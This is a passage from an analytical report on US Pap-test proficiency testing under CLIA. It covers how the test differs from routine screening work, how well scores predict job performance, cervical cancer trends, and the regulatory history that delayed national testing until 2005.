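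CLIAC expected a 20-slide test to make such guessing harder, because the guarantee would cover only four slides out of 20 instead of four out of ten. The second guaranteed high-grade slide in CMS's proposal would have undone part of this, because a reader who had found only one would know to look for another. Elimination mostly helps readers who are one or two slides short of a pass, and is of little use to someone who is unsure about half the slides. For readers that close to passing, the result may depend as much on knowing the rules as on recognising the cells.

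## How far does the test resemble ordinary work?

Congress wanted the test to take place "under normal working conditions" as far as practicable. Readers take it at a microscope, usually in their own laboratories, on slides prepared by a method they know. In most other respects it differs from a day's work, and *Competency assessment and proficiency testing* (2000) concluded that a cytology test "cannot duplicate normal working conditions". Some of these differences affect which mistakes readers make.

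### Abnormal slides are common in the test and rare at work

At least 10% of test slides are high-grade. According to 2009 data cited by Crothers and colleagues, less than 0.8% of patients' slides are high-grade in nine out of ten laboratories. A cytotechnologist who screens 50 slides a day in one of those laboratories would see at most about two high-grade slides a week.

Abnormal slides of all grades probably make up almost half of a typical ten-slide box, whereas only about one in 20 patients' slides is anything other than normal. Readers taking CAP's official test gave 251,478 answers to negative slides from 2006 to 2011. If CAP gave about 9,300 tests a year throughout, as it did in the first four years, each box held four or five negative slides on average. Each box also had to include at least one unsatisfactory slide, which leaves four or five abnormal ones.

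People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained cytologists showed the same effect in an experiment with photographs of cells. When half the photographs were abnormal, a group in Boston missed 17% of the abnormal ones and a group in South Wales missed 27%. When only 2% or 5% were abnormal, the miss rates rose to 30% in Boston and 42% in South Wales.

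When people miss more targets, they usually also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they demand stronger evidence before calling something abnormal. Another proposed explanation is that they get so used to answering "nothing there" that they sometimes do it by mistake. Fading attention doesn't seem to be the main cause of the extra misses.

Demanding stronger evidence when high-grade slides are rare is partly rational. Suppose that certain cells are ten times as likely to appear on a high-grade slide as on any other. If one slide in ten is high-grade, a slide with these cells has a 53% chance of being high-grade. The chance falls to 7% if 0.8% of slides are high-grade. A reader may therefore call a slide high-grade in the test and a similar one negative at work, despite recognising cells equally well in both.

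The closest evidence from real work comes from mammography. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra cases into the ordinary workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Six of them also read cases in a laboratory session where cancers were common, and they missed a smaller share of them. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because people may also take more care in an experiment.

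The test therefore probably underestimates how often readers miss lesions at work and overestimates how often they raise false alarms. This would matter less if the rarity of lesions affected all readers equally, because the weakest readers would still do worst. The experiments give only group averages, so they can't show whether some readers cope with rarity much better than others.

But a ten-slide test with a realistic mix would be useless. If 0.8% of slides were high-grade, 92% of the boxes would contain none. A test would need 125 slides to include one on average, and reading them would take ten hours at the fastest pace the law allows. Any short test therefore has to contain an unrealistically high share of abnormal slides.

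Work may come to resemble the test more closely as HPV testing spreads. When a laboratory tests for the virus first and reads Pap slides only from women who have it, a larger share of the slides is abnormal. Henry and Roberson (2023) report that this was still unusual in 2021, when only 22 of the laboratories that answered CAP's survey (9.6%) read any slides of this kind. Such slides made up more than a quarter of the total in only two laboratories. Vaccination against HPV has the opposite effect, because it makes high-grade lesions rarer.

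Many laboratories run the HPV test and the Pap test together. In 29% of the laboratories surveyed, cytologists know the HPV result before they screen the slide, and in 44% pathologists know it before they sign the report. A positive result means that a lesion is more likely, so they may look at the slide differently. According to Henry and Roberson, nobody has established whether knowing the result biases their reading.

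### The lawsuit over pace

In January 1993, the consumer groups Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen sued the health department over the test's time limit, arguing that it did not reflect normal working conditions. The 1992 rules let a cytotechnologist screen up to 100 patient slides in 24 hours and required the laboratory to allow at least eight hours for that number, or at most 12.5 slides an hour. For the test, the same rules allowed two hours for ten slides, or five an hour.

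A federal district court agreed in August 1995 that the rules did not strictly conform to the law. It ordered the department to propose new ones within 90 days and left the old ones in force in the meantime. In November the government proposed cutting the test time to 45 minutes for ten slides and 90 minutes for 20. That pace is slightly faster than the legal maximum at work, which is ten slides in 48 minutes.

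About 760 people and organisations commented, and nearly all opposed the change. According to CMS's summary, they said that 100 slides a day was a maximum, not a target, that readers work at different speeds, and that a test is more stressful than daily work. They also pointed out that test slides are more often abnormal, that their staining may look unfamiliar, and that the answer form differs from the laboratory's own.

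The department had also appealed. In May 1996 the appeals court reversed this part of the ruling and offered the department a choice. It could explain the original time limit adequately and reinstate it, or it could issue a final rule that took account of the comments. In March 2000 the department withdrew the 45-minute proposal and kept the two hours. It gave three reasons:

- Not everyone reads the maximum of 100 slides a day.
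- A test with more abnormal slides should take longer.
- Readers may need extra time for unfamiliar stains and forms.

The first reason is the strongest. Readers normally spend five to ten minutes on a slide, so ten slides take between 50 and 100 minutes. A careful cytotechnologist who screens 60 slides in eight hours spends eight minutes on each, and could have failed a 45-minute test by running out of time. Two hours is enough for this reader to work at a normal pace.

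The second reason relies on another unrealistic feature of the test, its high share of abnormal slides, and justifies only part of the extra time. If half the slides are abnormal and the others take 4.8 minutes each, two hours leaves 19 minutes for each abnormal slide.

The consumer organisations had a point, because the 1987 articles had blamed missed cancers partly on excessive workloads. Someone who reads ten slides accurately in two hours may still make mistakes on the ninetieth slide of a long day. But the 45-minute test wouldn't have detected this either, because it would have reproduced the speed of a full day's work without the fatigue.

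### No colleagues and no "atypical"

At work, a reader who is unsure about a slide can ask a colleague, look something up or report the cells as "atypical". During the test, readers may not discuss the slides or consult books or websites, and the answer sheet has no "atypical" category.

The test has no "atypical" category, although atypical results are a large part of everyday work. Henry and Roberson report that the median laboratory using ThinPrep slides has 2.0 atypical results for every definite lesion or cancer, so about two-thirds of these abnormal results fall in a category that the test doesn't offer. CMS defended the four categories as a way to limit the number of choices while keeping the general categories that most laboratories use. Another, practical reason to leave out "atypical" is that it expresses uncertainty, so a biopsy can't confirm it as it can confirm a lesion.

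Birdsong and colleagues objected most strongly to the ban on consultation. They wrote that the idea of readers working in isolation "is false for most practitioners", and that only a test allowing teamwork would reflect normal working conditions. They wanted to test the whole laboratory, which would also show whether its quality checks work. In their view, those checks should already reveal any reader who performs badly.

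Some of CAP's own data support the claim that teams do better. Before official testing began, laboratories in CAP's educational programme could submit a joint answer as well as individual ones. Laboratories answering jointly called negative slides high-grade 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.9% for individual cytotechnologists and 1.2% for individual pathologists. Crothers and colleagues take this as support for sharing difficult cases. But these figures cover only false alarms, so they don't show whether teams also miss fewer lesions.

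CMS replied that laboratory scores would probably have hidden the weak readers whom Maryland found by testing individuals. It also doubted that laboratories' own checks were enough, because inspectors who rescreened samples of already reported slides kept finding serious problems, including significant misdiagnoses. CMS took this as evidence that individual testing was still necessary.

CMS is right about the errors that matter most, because consultation helps only readers who have doubts. A cytotechnologist who overlooks abnormal cells has nothing to ask about and will report the slide as negative, so testing that person alone is realistic. Testing a reader alone is less realistic when they have found suspicious cells but can't decide what they are. At work, the safer of two equally uncertain readers is the one who asks for help, but the test can't give credit for that.

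### Screening with a computer

The 1992 rules are based on a person searching the whole slide, but many laboratories now use a computer for part of the search. Khalbuss and colleagues described the main systems in 2011. In the interactive ones, a machine scans the slide and selects the places most likely to contain abnormal cells, and a motorised microscope then shows each one to the cytotechnologist. One system shows ten of these fields and another shows 22. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing wrong in them, the laboratory can report the slide as negative, unless it selects the slide for a second reading. If anything looks suspicious, the cytotechnologist has to examine the whole slide by hand. Another type of system ranks the slides and files away those with the lowest scores without human review.

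The evidence on computer-assisted reading was mixed in 2011. In a large British trial, it was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or worse precancerous changes, while other studies suggested it was more sensitive.

An interactive system does much of the searching for abnormal cells. Birdsong and colleagues called it "totally inconsistent" with the law to test cytotechnologists who use these systems on traditional manual screening. Their complaint is fair, although these cytotechnologists still need to screen manually whenever the system shows them something suspicious. The larger problem is that a manual test can't detect errors specific to the new method. If the system fails to select the field with the abnormal cells, even an excellent cytotechnologist may report the slide as negative.

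### Glass and digital slides in Maryland

The regulation still requires glass slides, even though researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a computer-based test, CytoView, ready for trial in 1996. Of the readers who tried it in an early study, 64% thought it an acceptable alternative, but 68% preferred glass. They found the program slow and couldn't always bring the cells into sharp focus. Some also objected that it made everyone search the whole image, which most pathologists don't do at work.

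The second version, finished in 1999, ran faster and had a focusing control more like a microscope's. It also let a cytotechnologist mark suspicious areas and write comments for a pathologist, as cytotechnologists do with slides at work. The pathologist could then look at only the marked areas or at the whole image.

*Comparison of Cytology Proficiency Testing* (Gagnon, Inhorn and colleagues, 2005) reports how 111 Maryland readers did on this version and on the state's usual glass-slide test. The readers took the glass-slide test at their own microscopes and this version on a laptop that staff brought to the laboratory.

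| | Glass slides | Digital slides |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 99.2 | 96.8 |
| Lowest score | 90 | 70 |
| Readers who passed | 111 of 111 | 103 of 111 |

Three pathologists and five cytotechnologists failed the digital test, so the pass rate was 92.8%, not the published 93.8%. Without the four images that had fallen below 90% agreement, it rose to 99.1% (110 of 111).

Gagnon and colleagues concluded that a computer test can be equivalent to a glass-slide test if the slides in both are equally well validated. The results are encouraging, but they show only that competent readers can pass either test. Because nobody failed the glass test, the study couldn't show whether the two tests would identify the same weak readers. Maryland had also been testing its readers for years, so they knew the glass test well and had little experience with the computer test.

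In 2009, CMS proposed replacing the words "glass slides" with "cytology challenges", a term that covers digital images and computer-assisted screening. It also considered requiring programmes to pilot any new format first. The proposal was withdrawn and the 1992 wording remains, so a laboratory that reads patients' slides as digital images must still test its readers on glass.

### Digital cytology since 2025

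The rules for reading patients' slides on a screen have recently become stricter. CMS had let pathologists and other laboratory staff review digital images at remote sites that had no separate certificate. ASCP's *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025) reports that a revised memo of 23 September 2025 kept this arrangement for other laboratory work but ended it for cytology after six months. CMS had already ended the exemption for remote review of glass slides in 2023, according to CAP's *CMS action on remote sign-out raises questions. Here are the answers*.

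The restriction took effect on 23 March 2026. It limits where people can read slides, so a laboratory can still use digital images on its own certified premises. CMS bases the restriction on CLIA, which, as CAP explains, allows cytology slides to be screened only on a certified laboratory's premises.

Eight organisations had asked CMS to reconsider. Their letter, the Association for Pathology Informatics' *Continuation of Remote Digital Cytology Review under CLIA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), argues that the slide never leaves the laboratory and "only pixels are transmitted". It also warns that rural areas short of pathologists and cytotechnologists depend on remote review. ASCP met CMS in February 2026 to dispute its reading of the law (ASCP, 2026), but the restriction was still in force in July (CAP Today, *In support of remote cytology workflows*, 2026).

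CMS's position is easier to defend for cytotechnologists than for pathologists. The clause about premises, which CMS relies on, mentions only "screening", while the clause that requires proficiency testing covers people "screening or interpreting" slides. If Congress meant screening and interpreting as two different activities, the premises clause may not apply to a pathologist who interprets an image that a cytotechnologist has already screened.

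### Readers know that the result counts

Unlike ordinary work, the test has a pass mark. Readers know when they are taking it, and the scoring makes it safer to call a doubtful slide abnormal. Hughes and colleagues (2009) found that both cytotechnologists and pathologists called negative slides abnormal more often in CAP's 2006 test than in its educational programme, and described this as a possible "defensive strategy".

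In the larger comparison, based on 420,079 responses to negative slides, Crothers and colleagues found almost no change in how often readers called these slides high-grade, but the test used a larger share of easy ones. The rates for each kind of slide imply that if the mix had stayed the same as before testing, the overall rate would have risen from 1.0% to about 1.2%, an increase of about a quarter.

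Fear of failing may not account for all of that increase, because the test also forbids readers to discuss difficult slides with colleagues, which the educational programme encouraged. Joint answers contain fewer false alarms, so readers working alone might raise more of them even with nothing at stake. However, working alone should also make readers miss more lesions, and Moriarty and colleagues found that they missed fewer high-grade slides in the test than expected from the educational programme's results. Caution would explain both the extra false alarms and the fewer misses.

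The test gives many pathologists more help than the educational programme did, because they can see the cytotechnologist's marks and answers. This may be why their rate of false alarms fell for yeast infections, *Trichomonas* and repair. Cytotechnologists report most infections without involving a pathologist, so pathologists have less practice with them. Crothers and colleagues suggest that some pathologists accepted the cytotechnologist's answer after first disagreeing with it. If so, they were deferring to someone with more experience of harmless changes, which would also be sensible at work.

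## Does the score predict performance at work, and has testing helped patients?

The differences between the test and daily work matter less if the people who read patients' slides best still get the best scores. Checking this requires measuring test scores and work performance for the same readers. CLIAC recommended such research in 1993, and according to CMS, the CDC hired a contractor in January 1995 to compare test scores with actual work. Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues published the results in *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners* (1999), which appears to be the only direct comparison for the US test.

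### The rescreening study

For each of 81 screeners, the contractor rescreened about 500 cases that the screener had already reported. The slides came from 40,245 women. Each screener also took a ten-slide test on glass and a test on an early version of CytoView, the CDC's computer program. The researchers sorted every reading, at work and in the tests, into the four response categories.

On rescreening, 91% of the slides were negative, so a screener who called every slide negative would have been right 91% of the time but would fail any proficiency test. Keenlyside and colleagues therefore adjusted the work scores for the different mix of slides, then ranked the screeners by work score and by test score and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.24 for both the glass test and the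 computer test, using the scoring scheme for cytotechnologists.

In its 2009 account, CMS gives slightly different numbers, with 85 participants (73 cytotechnologists and 12 primary-screening pathologists) and 42,500 slides. Both versions come to about 500 slides per person, so four people probably dropped out before the final analysis.

### What does a correlation of 0.24 mean?

If we pick two of these readers at random, the one with the higher test score will also be better at work about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 58% figure, like those in the table below, assumes that both scores follow a bell curve.

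Suppose 1,000 readers take the test. The table shows how many of the 100 who perform worst at work would fail.

| Share of all readers who fail | Weakest 100 readers who fail | Weakest 100 who would fail if scores had no relation to work |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 3 |
| 10% | 19 | 10 |
| 20% | 34 | 20 |
| 50% | 67 | 50 |

The failure rate in the first row is close to the rate in most recent years. Thirty people fail, but only seven of them are among the weakest 100, so the test would miss 93 of the people it is supposed to find. The test still carries some information, because a weak reader is more than twice as likely to fail as the average reader. Even if half of all readers failed, a third of the weakest would still pass.

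Keenlyside and colleagues fairly concluded that a ten-slide test "gives some indication of the true performance of screeners". CMS called the correlation "moderate", which it explained as "unlikely to be a chance finding". CMS was right that chance is an unlikely explanation, because if there were no relation at all, only about 3% of studies of 81 people would find a correlation this far from zero. But in a large enough study, even a very weak correlation is unlikely to arise by chance. With 10,000 readers, this would be true of a correlation of 0.03, which would be useless for picking out weak readers. The study of 81 people was also too small to estimate the correlation precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.44.

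Critics of the test were more negative. In 2006 Birdsong and colleagues wrote that national testing had been delayed partly by doubts about whether scores match competence and whether testing improves patient care. They didn't discuss the one study that had measured how well scores match competence. *Competency assessment and proficiency testing*, published a year after that study, found no consensus on the value or validity of such tests and recommended using them only alongside other checks.

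CAP raised a different objection with the government in 2009, according to CAP Today. It said the test covers only two parts of proficiency, screening and interpretation, and leaves out deciding when to ask for a patient's history, consult a colleague or order another test. This is true, but it matters much more for pathologists than for cytotechnologists, because screening and interpretation are nearly the whole job when a cytotechnologist reports a slide as negative.

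### Would a better study have found a stronger relation?

The true correlation is probably stronger than the measured one, because both measures were noisy and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Luck can change a score on a ten-slide test a lot, and nobody had field-validated the slides or the computer images. *Comments on Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing* (Birdsong, 2006) cites a study of CAP's educational programme in which, for 18% of the unvalidated high-grade slides, fewer than half of the readers gave the exact reference answer. A wrong answer on a slide like that is weak evidence about the reader's skill.

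The work scores were less reliable than 500 slides per person suggests. About 45 of each person's slides were not negative, and only a few of these can have been high-grade. If 0.8% of the 500 were high-grade, which was a high share for a laboratory in 2009, each screener had about four. A screener who misses 15% of high-grade lesions has a 52% chance of getting all four right, and so a perfect score on the most serious kind of slide. For a few participants, the 500 slides didn't include all four categories. CMS also lists as a limitation that the diagnoses on the rescreened slides had not been confirmed by agreement among three pathologists, which the test requires for its own slides.

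Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between readers. Nobody has published these reliabilities for the study, so the values here are only illustrative. For a ten-slide test, a reliability of 0.2 is plausible if readers' true accuracy varies by about four percentage points around 92%. If the reliability of the work scores was 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.24/√(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.76. The skill the test measures could therefore be closely related to the skill readers need at work.

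That would support testing in general, but not a test of ten slides. An employer sees a single noisy test score, so the correlation should be corrected only for noise in the work scores, which gives 0.24/√0.5, or 0.34. At that correlation, a test that failed a tenth of all readers would catch 24 of the weakest 100 instead of 19. Under the same assumptions, the total score from six yearly tests would have a correlation of about 0.59 with true performance at work.

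Field validation has removed some of the noise since then, but it may not have raised the correlation. Validated slides are easier, and when nearly everyone scores 90 or 100, the scores can hardly rank readers. The average score on Maryland's validated test was 99.2. Difficulty and the share of abnormal slides could both affect how well a test predicts work, but the Pap study didn't vary either of them. Researchers have varied both in mammography, where the earlier evidence was inconsistent. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 83 radiologists to one of four test sets to find out whether cancer prevalence or lesion difficulty changes the correlation.

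The result also can't be extended to pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist, because the study included none of them and their test scores depend partly on the cytotechnologist's reading. A testing programme told the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee in 2006 that pathologists had given the same answer as their cytotechnologist 90% of the time, and some members thought many pathologists "rubber stamp" the first reading. The 90% is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. In 2005, cytotechnologists put 92% of test slides in the right category and pathologists with a cytotechnologist 94%, so two readers working independently would have agreed on at least 86% of the slides just by both being right.

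### Why do so few readers fail if they miss 15% of high-grade lesions?

Keenlyside and colleagues found that the screeners had originally called 15% of the high-grade slides and 16% of the low-grade slides normal. A reader who missed high-grade slides at this rate would automatically fail a test with one such slide 15% of the time. With two high-grade slides, the reader would miss at least one 28% of the time (1 − 0.85²).

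The recorded rates are far lower. In 2005, 3.7% of cytotechnologists' tests ended in automatic failure, and in CAP's test over the next two years, readers called only about 1% of high-grade slides negative. Differences between readers can't explain the gap. Fewer people would fail a test with two high-grade slides if a few very weak readers made most of the misses, but even in the extreme case, where 15% of readers miss every high-grade lesion and the rest miss none, 15% would fail.

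This is largely because test slides are easier. *Cytologic Features of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* cites earlier studies in which the abnormal cells in missed high-grade lesions tended to be few, small and pale. Slides like these seldom reach the test. Readers in CAP's educational programme called 5.3% of unvalidated conventional high-grade slides negative, and that figure is a better starting point for a comparison with ordinary work.

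Lesions are also much rarer at work. In the experiment with photographs of cells, making abnormal pictures rare raised the miss rate by between one half and three quarters. The same increase would raise a miss rate of 5.3% to 8% or 9%, which is about a third of the way to 15%. This is a rough estimate, because the effect may be different for slides.

Errors in the rescreening could account for the rest. Suppose a screener's 500 slides really include four high-grade ones and about 455 negative ones. If the rescreener wrongly calls one of the negative slides high-grade, the screener seems to have missed one lesion in five, even if the screener read every slide correctly. A false alarm on one in 640 negative slides would produce an apparent miss rate of 15%. Readers taking CAP's official test made this mistake on about one negative slide in 110. The rescreeners may have been much more accurate,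 but with so few high-grade slides, they would have had to be almost perfect to measure the miss rate well.

Readers may also have improved since the study ended in 1997, some of the weaker ones may have left, and the scoring encourages test-takers to answer "high-grade" when in doubt. The gap therefore does not prove that the screeners of the 1990s were dangerous or that the test measures nothing, but it does mean that a 1% miss rate on the test is no guide to the miss rate in practice.

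### Cervical cancer rates since 2005

A test that fails to identify individual weak readers could still help patients, for example by making everyone study. The most obvious measure of such an effect is the rate of cervical cancer. Crothers and colleagues report 14.79 new invasive cases per 100,000 women in 1975, 6.93 in 2006 and 6.73 in 2011. The rate kept falling after testing began, but by only 3% from 2006 to 2011.

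*Trends in cervical cancer incidence and mortality in the United States, 1975–2018* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from registries that cover about a tenth of the population. It uses software to select the years in which the trend changed.

| | Earlier trend, per year | Later trend, per year |
|---|---|---|
| New cases, all types | −2.7% (1990–2006) | −0.5% (2006–2018) |
| New cases, squamous cell carcinoma | −4.4% (1997–2005) | −0.8% (2005–2018) |
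| Deaths in the whole country | −3.4% (1995–2004) | −0.7% (2004–2018) |

The later decline in new cases of all types is so small that it could be chance. Progress slowed almost exactly when national testing began, but a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show that the test did harm. For the same reasons, a faster decline would not have shown that the test worked.

One reason is that the cancer develops slowly. Many of the women diagnosed in the first years of testing already had lesions before 2005 that someone had missed or never looked for. Deaths come later still. The decline in deaths slowed from 2004, before national testing started.

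Over the same period, the HPV vaccine arrived, in 2006, and HPV tests and newer ways of preparing slides were spreading. *Trends in Human Papillomavirus–Associated Cancers, Demographic Characteristics, and Vaccinations in the US* reports that among women aged 20 to 24, new cases fell 2.3% a year before the vaccine and 9.5% a year after it, with no such change in older groups. The decline has also slowed in recent years in Canada, where CLIA doesn't apply, according to *The Path to Eliminating Cervical Cancer in Canada*. Canada's rate fell from 9.0 per 100,000 in 2002 to 8.0 in 2016, or less than 1% a year.

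The most important reason is that misreading causes only a small share of cervical cancers. A member of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee said in 2006 that 90% of them occur in women who have never had a Pap test, have not had one for five years, or had an abnormal result that nobody followed up properly. The member attributed 5% to 10% of missed cases to errors of interpretation. If that is also roughly their share of all cervical cancers, misreading accounts for 670 to 1,340 of the 13,360 new cases expected in 2025. If the proficiency test prevented a tenth of these, there would be 67 to 134 fewer cancers a year. That would be worthwhile, but nobody could detect it in the national total, which would vary by about 115 from one year to the next through chance alone.

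Comparing states doesn't solve this problem. Maryland tested its readers years before the rest of the country, but it has only about 2% of the US population. By the same calculation, testing would prevent one to three of the state's roughly 270 cancers a year.

### Has anyone shown that testing helps?

In 2010 the CDC gave CAP an agreement to study how laboratories check the quality of their Pap testing. Crothers describes months of surveys, literature reviews and working-group meetings that led to a consensus conference in June 2011. *The role of proficiency testing in ensuring quality* (Howell, Nayar and colleagues, 2013) reports the findings of the working group on the proficiency test. According to Crothers and colleagues, the conference found that most laboratories do not retrain a reader after a first failure, and that more than 99% of readers pass within three attempts.

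Crothers and colleagues took these results to mean that most readers are proficient and that removing the few who fail brings only slight gains. They also wrote in 2014 that there was "no solid, peer-reviewed evidence that Pap PT improves patient care". These conclusions don't fit together well. A high pass rate can show that readers are competent only if the test is a good measure of competence, and in that case the people who never passed were probably a real danger to patients, even if there were few of them.

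The finding about retraining is more damaging, because making weak readers better is one of the main ways a test could improve care. Readers may still study on their own to avoid failing, but nobody has measured whether this improves their work. The later studies of the test, including those by Ducatman and by Crothers and colleagues, analysed mistakes on test slides. No study since 1999 appears to have compared test scores with the same readers' results on patients' slides.

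This leaves the benefit unproven but doesn't rule it out. The conference compared laboratories' practices and opinions, not patients with and without tested readers, and a modest benefit couldn't be detected in cancer rates. A rough calculation shows how large such a benefit might be. In 2005, 104 people failed and never passed a retest. Suppose that each had read 2,000 slides a year, that 0.8% of these were high-grade, and that these readers missed 30% of the high-grade slides while their replacements missed 15%. Replacing them would have prevented about 250 missed high-grade lesions a year. If a later Pap test would have caught 70% of these anyway, and 30% of the rest would eventually have become cancer, the departures would have prevented about 22 cancers for each year these people would otherwise have worked.

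The true figure is probably lower. With a correlation of 0.24, the average person who fails is only slightly weaker at work than other readers, at about the 33rd percentile for those who failed in 2005. Many of those who left were primary-screening pathologists, some of whom may have read very few slides. In early 2006 Birdsong, speaking for the American Society of Cytopathology, put the direct and indirect costs of testing at more than $10 million. By then 99 people had dropped out or failed four times, so his estimate comes to about $100,000 for each of them. CMS's own estimate of the yearly cost was much lower.

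Testing may also have changed how people read patients' slides. Readers who learned to call doubtful slides high-grade on the test might do the same at work, which would catch more lesions but also send more healthy women for colposcopy. The existing studies compare the official test with an educational programme, so they can't show whether this has happened.

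## Why did testing start only in 2005, and why were the rules never rewritten?

Congress ordered the test in 1988 and the government wrote its rules in 1992, but until 2005 the federal requirement applied in practice only to people who read Pap tests from Maryland. For most of that time, nobody could offer a test that covered the whole country.

### The rules of 1990 and 1992

According to CMS, the health department's first proposal, in May 1990, would have tested readers on 20 glass slides twice a year, or 40 slides a year instead of today's ten. Testing programmes would have visited every laboratory unannounced once a year and held at least four announced sessions in each state. Anyone who failed the first test would have had 500 slides rescreened.

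The scoring, however, was more lenient than today's. Each slide was worth between −1 and 2 points, and the pass mark was 80%. On a 20-slide test with a maximum of 40 points, a reader who made the most serious mistake twice and got everything else right would have passed with 85%. A third such mistake would have lowered the score to 77.5%, a fail. The final rule of 1992 added automatic failure for missing a single high-grade slide.

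The department received 900 letters about the proposal. Many objected to testing twice a year, to testing individuals instead of laboratories, and to scoring pathologists and cytotechnologists in the same way. The final rule halved the number of slides, cut testing to once a year and introduced separate scoring grids, but it also raised the pass mark to 90. Nearly 300 more comments followed, most of them hostile. Some predicted that nobody could test individuals nationally with glass slides, and nobody managed to for the next 12 years.

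### Twelve years without a national test

The 1992 rule gave readers until January 1994 to enrol in an approved programme. By then no programme had met the requirements, so the government moved the deadline to January 1995 and applied it only in states where an approved programme was available.

In March 1993 the CDC advertised for a contractor to collect the 26,000 reference slides it thought a national test would need. That is enough for 2,600 boxes of ten, or one box for every five people who took the test in 2005. Nobody made an offer, but professional organisations and individuals wrote to say the collection would cost too much and take too long to assemble and maintain.

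Two states tried to run their own programmes. Maryland's was approved in May 1994 and began testing under the federal rules the next year. It covered everyone who read slides from Maryland residents, including people working in other states, but didn't have enough slides to serve the rest of the country. Wisconsin applied in 1993 and gave up in October 1994 because it couldn't collect enough slides even for its own readers. CMS is inconsistent about how far Wisconsin got. It reports in the text of its account that the state withdrew its application, but in the chronology of the same document that CMS had already approved the programme.

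The government was partly responsible for the shortage, because it kept a regulation that specified "glass slides". Digital images would have eased the shortage, since any number of people can read the same image. In 1993 CLIAC recommended changing the regulations where necessary to allow alternatives to glass. Two years later the government asked the public about computer-based tests and received about 350 comments. Some people were apprehensive, but many thought a national glass-slide test impossible and suggested how a computer-based one might work. The CDC had its second working prototype by 1999, but CMS didn't propose to change the regulation's wording until 2009.

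The need for slides may not fully explain the delay after 1997, when CAP applied to run a national test. CAP already had slides from its educational programme, and it would later test more than 9,000 people a year. CMS agreed that CAP could use a laboratory's own staff as proctors, which removed one large expense. But CMS found that CAP's application, and everything CAP submitted over the next seven years, fell short of the regulations. CMS doesn't specify which requirements CAP failed to meet.

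The Midwest Institute for Medical Education, a non-profit company in Indiana, applied in March 2004 and was approved by September. The duty to enrol depended only on whether a programme was available, so this single approval extended the duty to the whole country. CAP Today's *Past now present with cytology PT* (2005) called the requirement a "sleeper" provision of the 1988 law. Because the regulation didn't require field validation, the first national test could begin with slides that no large group of ordinary readers had tried beforehand.

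In November 2004, CAP asked for a one-year moratorium. CAP and ASCP also asked CMS to review their own programmes quickly so they could start in January, but neither qualified in time. CMS went ahead with the Midwest Institute alone. It had little legal ground for waiting, since a test was now available and the House committee behind the 1988 law had written that it didn't want exemptions even "merely because such testing is not currently available".

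### A gradual start

CMS gave laboratories three deadlines:

- By 30 June 2005, they had to enrol everyone who read Pap tests.
- By 2 April 2006, each of these people had to have taken the test at least once.
- By 31 December 2006, each of them had to have passed.

CMS called this an "educational approach" and extended it for a second year in *State Survey Agency (SA) Responsibilities for 2006 Regarding Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2006). The name is a little misleading because the approach spared cooperative laboratories from sanctions, but the retests, remedial training and restrictions on work applied to readers from the beginning.

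Only 4% of laboratories needed the extra months in 2006 to finish the first round, and by June of that year everyone subject to the 2005 test had taken it. The profession complained that the programme was punitive, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that CMS seemed to be "inappropriately stressing education over regulation" (quoted by Westgard, a website on laboratory quality).

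CMS approved a revised application from CAP in September 2005, and CAP began testing in January 2006. ASCP took over the Midwest Institute's programme the following month. From then on, the two organisations that ran the national tests were also among the leading critics of the rules.

### What the critics wanted

Some critics objected to the law itself. Thomas Sodeman, then CAP's president-elect, told CAP Today that the federal government was interfering with the states' right to license physicians. He pointed out that nobody makes radiologists read ten X-rays and score 90%. This is true, but it could equally be an argument for testing radiologists. Mary Kass, CAP's president, said Maryland's test drove pathologists out of the field, because reading Pap tests pays too little to be worth the trouble for someone who sees only a few. She said the work there had moved to fewer laboratories.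 Whether that harmed patients depends on how well the people who left had read Pap tests, and Kass gave no evidence about this.

R. Marshall Austin, president of the American Society of Cytopathology, thought the 1987 scandal was about laboratories pushing qualified people to read too many slides, and that the legal limit on workload had dealt with that problem better than a test could. He also compared New York, which had tested its readers since the 1960s, with other states and found that its results had steadily fallen behind theirs. The comparison is weak evidence against testing, because cancer rates depend far more on who gets screened than on misread slides.

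In April 2006, Birdsong and colleagues set out the demands of a consortium of six professional bodies. The consortium wanted field validation, a milder scoring grid, a test every five years, and a requirement that applied to the laboratory instead of the individual.

To support the longer interval, the consortium argued that there was no evidence that skills fade within a year, and that medical boards re-examine physicians only every six to ten years. But yearly testing also makes up for the test being short. Under a five-year interval, a weak reader who passed by luck could work for five years before the next test. The consortium didn't ask for a longer test to compensate.

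The consortium based its case for testing laboratories on its reading of the statute. The law requires periodic confirmation that individuals are proficient but doesn't specify how, so the consortium thought that enrolling the laboratory would be enough. This reading is hard to accept, because the same sentence also requires "on-site proficiency testing of such individuals". In any case, the government had ruled out changing the statute. Howerton (2006), in *Process for Revising Regulations for Cytology Proficiency Testing*, told CLIAC in February that the CDC and CMS would revise only the regulation.

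CAP belonged to the consortium but declined to endorse its paper. It shared the criticisms but wanted to replace the programme instead of repairing it. The other organisations also disagreed with each other. ASCP asked CLIAC for a test every two or three years, with compulsory education in the years between. The American Society for Cytotechnology wanted testing to continue without sanctions until the government had revised the rules. It also suggested a three-year interval and a limit of two retests, whereas the existing rule sets no limit on retests.

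### Two bills that died in the Senate

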